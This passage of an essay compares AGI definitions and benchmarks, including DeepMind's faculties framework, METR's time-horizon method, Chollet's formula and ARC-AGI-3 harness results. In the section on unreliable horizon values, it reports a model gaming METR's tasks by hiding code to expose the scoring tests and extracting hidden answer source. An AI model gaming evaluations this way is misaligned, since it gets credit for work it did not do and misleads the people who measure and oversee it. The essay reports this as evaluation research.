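### The cognitive framework of 2026

DeepMind's later framework goes into more detail. The paper by Burnell and colleagues is dated 16 March 2026, and the company announced it the next day. Its ten "faculties" come from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. (The psychometric definition also has ten abilities, but its list is different.)

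Learning is now separate from metacognition in the list and has six kinds: forming concepts, associating events, learning from reward and punishment, learning by watching, learning through practice, and learning languages. Memory is a separate faculty because a system can learn a new fact and later lose it, which is a different failure from never learning it.

In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and say that "truly robust and adaptive behavior" requires learning and *retaining* new knowledge and skills over time. This is close to requiring learning from use. As in the earlier paper, they judge a system by what it accomplishes, not by how it does so.

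In the proposed test, evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties, kept private so that it cannot have seen the answers. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they draw up a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They don't say which profile would amount to AGI.

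The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a different standard from the "skilled adults" of 2023. Suppose 10% of this group can read music, and a system reads it better than a fifth of those who can and everyone who can't. The system is at the 20th percentile of skilled adults, well short of Competent, but at the 92nd percentile of the whole sample. The difference should be small for an ability everybody uses, such as attention, but it could be large for legal or medical knowledge, which the framework includes under memory.

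So far this is a plan for a test, and learning is one of the least finished parts. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) listed learning among the five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation and announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities.

Designers of learning tests must also decide how to treat the harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people use the system as a whole. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A system that looks up a historical date online hasn't shown that it remembers the date. They let each test's designer decide how to handle such cases, and ask only that the people compared with the system get the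 same tools.

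## METR's time horizon: how long a task a system can finish

A test can show whether an agent plans well and recovers from its mistakes only if the tasks are long enough to require both. This suggests grading systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo based a definition of AGI on this idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a way to measure that length.

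Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts, and the AI may take any amount of time. A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would have to pass exams, diagnose patients and learn the rules of new games. For a 1-month AGI, Ngo's examples include founding a startup and becoming proficient in a new field. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects almost always break down into parts that someone can do without keeping the whole project in mind.

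Ngo chose duration because staying coherent over a long time is hard, even for people. Language models also struggle because the longer they work, the less their situation resembles those in their training. In 2023 he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

This definition requires breadth as well as duration. A system that could complete a year-long software project but failed at most one-hour tasks outside software would not even be a 1-hour AGI. Ngo did not supply a set of tasks, so his verdicts on existing systems were impressions. METR has one, but it covers a much narrower range of work than the definition requires.

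### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. The longest take up to 30 hours.

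METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate.

The model then attempts each task in a harness several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a success or a failure.

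Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so *p* is 50% whatever β is.

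Suppose the fit gives a model an *h* of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86. For a 30-minute task, the difference between the natural logarithms of 120 and 30 is 1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.19, so the predicted chance of success is σ(1.19), or 77%. For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives 23%.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%. Since σ(1.39) is 80%, the logarithms must differ by 1.39 / 0.86, or about 1.61. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one-fifth of its 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. This ratio is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

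METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, though people often take it for the time an AI agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so horizons are not comparable with the lengths of Claude Code's turns, which Anthropic measured in elapsed time.

### The results since GPT-4

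In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Version 1.1, before the correction |
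| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | Version 1.1, before the correction |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | Version 1.1, before the correction |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | Version 1.1, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | Version 1.1, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Version 1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | Version 1.1, corrected |
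| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Depends on the scoring of cheating | Version 1.1, corrected |

In the original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In Version 1.1, it doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks, since the new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the first GPT-4's by 35%.

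METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a 20 November update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete work that would occupy a person for roughly a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are less certain than those in the table.

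### Why the largest values are unreliable

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. To find the length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and the best models fail relatively few tasks of any length. METR had also timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives these reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for not taking the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

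Cheating can make an even bigger difference. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

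Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The second figure is presumably so high because Sol then has very few failures, so the fitted curve falls to 50% only far beyond the length of the longest tasks. Neither figure is a good estimate of ability. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as failure ignores that the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

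The human completion times are another source of uncertainty. METR averages only the successful attempts, which probably understates the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that including the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

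The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

### What long tasks require

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work. Without that requirement, a long task could be just a lot of short ones, and duration would be a poor criterion for AGI. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

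Such tasks require the capacity for autonomy, as distinct from permission to work alone. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating actions that had already failed; o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and it planned badly or chose the wrong tools slightly more often. o1's failures came on harder tasks, and the samples are small. These counts suggest that models got better at recovering from errors, but they are weaker evidence of better planning.

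Long tasks may also require learning. An agent that spends hours debugging has to use what it discovered at the start. But the time horizon, like any single score, doesn't separate learning during the task from prior knowledge.

### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found that horizons in other fields follow similar trends but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a one-day horizon in software is therefore not a 1-day AGI in Ngo's sense. To use duration as a criterion of generality, METR would need horizons for many fields and a rule for combining them.

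METR has begun to test less clear-cut work. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a test of conceptual argument. The November update also covers open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

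A 50% success rate isn't enough for reliable work either, but the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those with some confidence.

For tasks in general, though, requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon drastically. In the worked example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 34 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

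The gap between METR's tests and actual work also seems large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Completion rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

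In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate 80% horizons for such work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice.

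Part of the gap may come from whose times are measured. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A task that takes a contractor four hours might therefore take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. If the company figures assume employees who know the code, this could explain much of the difference from METR's four hours. It would not explain all of it, because Naam finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between the company data and estimated horizons for newer models.

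The maintainers' advantage comes largely from what they learned on the job. METR deliberately excludes this advantage by making its tasks self-contained, and equates a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. This is fair to a model that has never seen the project, but it compares the model with people who have not yet had a chance to learn on the job.

METR doesn't give the model that chance either, because each run is independent and nothing the model learns on one task carries over to the next. Remembering yesterday's attempt would help in a job, but it would spoil this measurement. As a result, a system that learns from use can have the same horizon as one that never does.

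METR's definition of a task excludes even more of this learning. It would not count a year of bookkeeping as one year-long task, because the work consists mainly of short tasks. Yet a bookkeeper who remembers last month's corrections will do this month's accounts better.

### Whether a month-long task contains learning

Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours and extrapolated that the 50% horizon would pass this length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon is already longer than a month, but the estimate comes from extending a curve, not from observing Sol on month-long tasks. The evidence that a real month-long horizon would give about learning depends on what people do during the month.

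A commenter on Ngo's post described spending a month or two on the early design of a new type of lidar, a device that measures distance with lasers. Most of the effort went into developing concepts specific to the device. By the end, the commenter could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser, even if nobody had asked about that before. The commenter thought language models could never do such work without new algorithms, but might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which also takes a person a month.

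Ngo replied that his framework already covers the lidar case, because a month of original research is a one-month task. He thought it unfair to ask an AI the specific questions an expert had just spent a month studying. His definition does seem to include learning, since he also lists becoming proficient in a new field as a one-month task. But METR's horizon would include as much learning only if its month-long tasks resembled the lidar project more than the book summary.

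Even then, the system would have shown only that it learns within a task, not that the improvement lasts into later ones. The difference is sometimes small, because if an agent works better in week four thanks to notes it wrote in week one, its developer can keep the notes for the next project. Deleting them would be a restriction imposed by the developer, like not permitting an agent to work alone when it is able to. But anything the agent had learned only in context would still be lost when the task ended. A successful month also doesn't show that the system could keep accumulating skills for years without losing old ones.

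A month-long horizon could make learning from use less necessary for long assignments. Suppose an agent needs two days to study a client's accounts and forgets everything when the assignment ends. Studying would take up a tenth of a 20-day assignment, which the client might accept. But the agent would need the same two days before answering a ten-minute question about those accounts, while an experienced bookkeeper could answer right away. A faster agent would spend less time studying, but it could still study only what someone had recorded.

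The lidar commenter gave a more extreme example, the physicist Edward Witten, who can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he has thought about the subject for years. The length of a task is thus a poor guide to how much experience it requires. Ngo's definition partly hides this because it counts only the second the expert takes to answer, not the years of preparation.

Another commenter disputed Ngo's claim that a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, pointing out that it takes longer than a year to become a surgeon or learn higher mathematics from scratch. Ngo's argument that longer projects break down into separate parts is weak here, since a surgeon in the fifth year of training relies on skills from the first four. The commenter argued that even an AI that could do every existing job would fall short of people if it could not learn new ones as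 they arose.

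## Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI: how efficiently a system learns

An evaluator can measure learning directly by giving a system an unfamiliar task and recording how much experience it needs to become good at it. François Chollet based a definition of intelligence and a series of tests, ARC-AGI, on this idea. He rejected, among others, a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that measures only what an agent achieves.

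### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses this definition mathematically. An agent repeatedly acts, then receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Always guessing one is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

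The agent's intelligence, Υ, is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

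Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits with a weight of 1/8 and one of 6 bits with a weight of 1/64. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the more complex one scores 0.113. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the more complex one scores 0.078.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence is linked to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Also, nobody can calculate *K* exactly for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the formula into a usable test is not straightforward.

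Learning matters in this measure because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter hold that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience, while intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows. But the formula counts only rewards, so an agent whose designer had built in the right moves for the simplest environments would score as well there as an agent that worked them out.

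### How to buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at a task by writing the knowledge into the system, as the programmers of a chess computer do, or by supplying more and more training data. His simplest example of the second method is a lookup table that stores a good action for each situation in its training data and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough recorded play of any one video game, the table could master that game but would be useless at a different one.

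OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

People tend to be impressed by such systems because skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine, because its skill may show only the intelligence of its engineers.

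### The formula, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In slightly simplified notation:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *D* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Suppose one of the tasks is a card game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 100 bits long.

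- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and *ω* is the value someone places on reaching it. Let their product be 1.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one particular sequence of practice hands, moves and feedback, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system plays well enough, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.
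- *P* stands for priors, the share of the 100 bits that the system has at the start. If it already has 10 of them, *P* is 0.1. Knowing French makes almost no difference.
- *E* stands for experience, the new and relevant information that practice offers, added up step by step and again divided by 100 bits. A slow learner that needs to see the same rule three times pays for it three times.
- *D* is the difficulty of generalisation. Take the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that would have played the practice hands perfectly. *D* is the share of the 100 bits that is still missing. It is zero if real games contain nothing that practice didn't cover.

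The table compares three invented systems that all become equally good at the game.

| System | *P* | *E* | *D* | *D* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| System with most of the game built in | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A system that started with the complete program would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise. Chollet accepts this, as Wang does, and distinguishes high skill from high intelligence.

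In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to this kind of efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That doubt is a good objection to treating Chollet's formula as the meaning of "intelligence," which Chollet doesn't do. He offers the formula as a useful target for research and says other definitions may be equally valid.

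Chollet also thinks intelligence is always relative to a chosen range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range people can assess meaningfully. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted one scale for all possible minds. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb mountains but doesn't equip anyone for the surface of Venus.

### The static puzzles

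Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on the lengths of shortest programs. ARC-AGI-1, the test he published with it, is instead designed to keep the formula's terms roughly equal for all test-takers. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, such as a pattern with a gap and the same pattern completed. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid.

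The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which keeps *P* similar for people and machines. The small number of examples limits *E*. Every puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles are kept private. Both measures are meant to keep *D* high.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the history of the scores. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the model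 of that name had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

The foundation suspects that developers produced some of this skill, perhaps unintentionally, by training models on similar puzzles. A model can generate millions of these puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Few private puzzles will then differ much from those it has practised. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

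### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The official prompt tells it that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what winning involves, so it has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine the rules the agent discovered in earlier ones.

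The foundation describes this as a test of exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy". The test therefore requires some of the capacity for autonomy as well as learning. However, "goal-setting" overstates what the agent does, because it only has to infer a goal the designer has already chosen.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and the other half are for a competition. To make sure each game was new, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on their first try. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this requirement, so 100% is not the score of an average person.

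### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people who were also playing for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer does not lower the score.

For each level, the human baseline *h* is the upper median of the action counts of the people who completed it, so if four people did, it is the third-lowest count. If the agent needs *a* actions, its level score is:

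*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Using twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 25%, and using ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores as high as 1.32, but *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's version, which squares first. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since it could then score at most 4% on that level.

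Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the first levels are easy enough to pass by luck. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

An agent might play a five-level game with a baseline of 20 actions per level, finishing level 1 in 10 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 40 before getting stuck. Its level scores would be 1.15, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and their weighted average would be (1.15 + 2 + 0.75) / 15, or 26%. If it had needed only 10 actions on each of the first three levels, the average would have been 46%, but an agent that completes only those levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

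So a low score can mean that an agent failed or that it succeeded slowly. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

These are the scores on the private games for commercial models. The first uses the figures that ARC Prize published in April.

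| Model | Month tested (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize also changed the standard harness slightly. According to a copy of its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward and did not retest the six models it had already tested. The new wording might explain a small part of the rise since March, but hardly a rise this large.

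The two harnesses differ in what they keep from a model's earlier turns. Bigio and Sanders noticed in July that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use the same settings for every provider to keep comparisons fair.

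By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from both its standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

### Where the learning takes place

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so they can't explain the 37-point gap. Whatever Astra learned about a game was in its reasoning and notes, and it did much worse when it lost the reasoning. This is in-context learning, helped by a harness that preserves the context.

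The results at different reasoning settings support this explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much Astra reasoned before acting. With the adapter, every setting scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Extra thinking probably helped most when Astra had to rediscover what it had already worked out. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

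The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. The adapter doesn't contain the rules of any game. Astra had to discover them, and the adapter only preserved what Astra found. ARC Prize originally worried about harnesses that researchers design around particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the harness contained a strategy for the first game rather than a general ability to learn.

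The adapter also gives the fairer comparison with people, since the human testers remembered what they were thinking a move earlier. But the standard score is useful too, because it measures how well a model that has to rely on notes recognises what will matter later and writes it down. Astra did this fairly well, using a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but it evidently left out a lot that it needed.

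A third harness let Astra write and run code, and Astra stored what it learned as software. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. This closely resembles Chollet's 2019 picture of intelligence, in which a system produces a "skill program" that then does the task.

### Whether fewer actions mean better learning

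With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments.

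*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. By Chollet's formula, this is true only if the players start with similar knowledge. Counting actions is a way to estimate *E*, but the formula divides by *P* + *E*, and nobody has measured *P* for Astra. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on thousands of similar ones. Chollet wrote in 2019 that people should not use such a test for AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. Any model trained on much of the internet seems to have such extra knowledge, though the human testers had presumably played video games before, too.

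Counting actions also leaves out expense. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

It is also unclear which ability the games test. ARC Prize's analysis of earlier models, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, holds that the games isolate abstract reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that performance depends on perception, not planning. ARC Prize's best evidence against this is the 97.1% result, because Opus 4.6 received the grids in the usual format and still solved the game. But that harness let the model analyse its observations with code, which may have made them easier to perceive.

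### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra meaningful progress but does not claim Astra is AGI, though others drew that conclusion from the score. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and fixed goals, and so lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

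This is consistent with its definition, because 55 games are a very small sample of "any skill". Failing them would have been stronger evidence against AGI than succeeding is for it. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not move the threshold after seeing the result.

Other teams have since reported similar scores with older models. The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, report 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, using a harness that stores the game's history in files and lets the model search them. They also cite a score of 100% for Opus 5 with a harness from Nvidia. If these figures are right, memory and tools made an even bigger difference to Opus 5 than to Astra. But the scores are self-reported. *Schema* (2026) notes that the private sets are not available for general academic use, so outside teams generally work with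 the public games. ARC Prize considers these games materially easier and does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress towards AGI.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Some researchers who also put learning first want to abandon the term AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by whether they require a system to *do* tasks or to *learn* to do them, and choose learning. Their group includes Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills.

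Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general" because people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is weak compared with a computer. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they don't notice the many things they can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with limited resources does better by specialising, so separate AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

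Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these. They are right that people can master only a tiny share of all possible tasks, but this is an argument against calling human intelligence universal, which Chollet doesn't do. The chess example is weaker still, because showing that Carlsen's level can be beaten doesn't show that his abilities are narrow.

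They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a scale can rank agents that never reach the top. The criticism of OpenAI's definition is better, because evaluators would need an endless list of tests to check whether a system can already do most work, whereas they could measure how fast it learns on a sample of new tasks.

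SAI also needs a sample of tasks, however, because it covers everything people can do and more. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks but don't define "utility". More seriously, measuring speed alone doesn't control for prior knowledge. A system that already knows most of a task will seem to learn it almost instantly, so developers could get a high score by giving it that knowledge in advance, as Chollet described. To prevent this, SAI would need a rule for deciding when a task is new.

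### Fast learning and lasting learning

Speed of adaptation also doesn't show how long the new skill lasts. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to retain the skill from one level to the next, but it starts each game without anything it learned in the others. The median human attempt took only 7.4 minutes, but someone who returned to the same game a month later would probably remember at least part of how it works. Playing did not change Astra's weights, so it would have to discover the rules again unless someone had saved its notes.

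A system could also score very highly on Chollet's formula without ever learning from use. For simplicity, Chollet assumed that a system begins each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he thought it would be easy to extend the formula to lifelong learning. Detecting whether a system learns from use would require a different test that compares its later performance with and without its earlier experience.

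ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, including skills like surgery that take years to learn. A defender of the formula could say that a fast enough learner doesn't need to remember a task, since it can learn the task again whenever it comes up, but this is more plausible for a game that takes a few minutes than for surgery.

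## The psychometric definition: ten abilities and a zero for memory

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system would still know a game a month later. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes lasting memory among the ten abilities an AGI must have. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 scored zero for lasting memory.

"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It compares the AI with one person rather than with the combined knowledge of every expert, and it does not consider economic value. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the definition.

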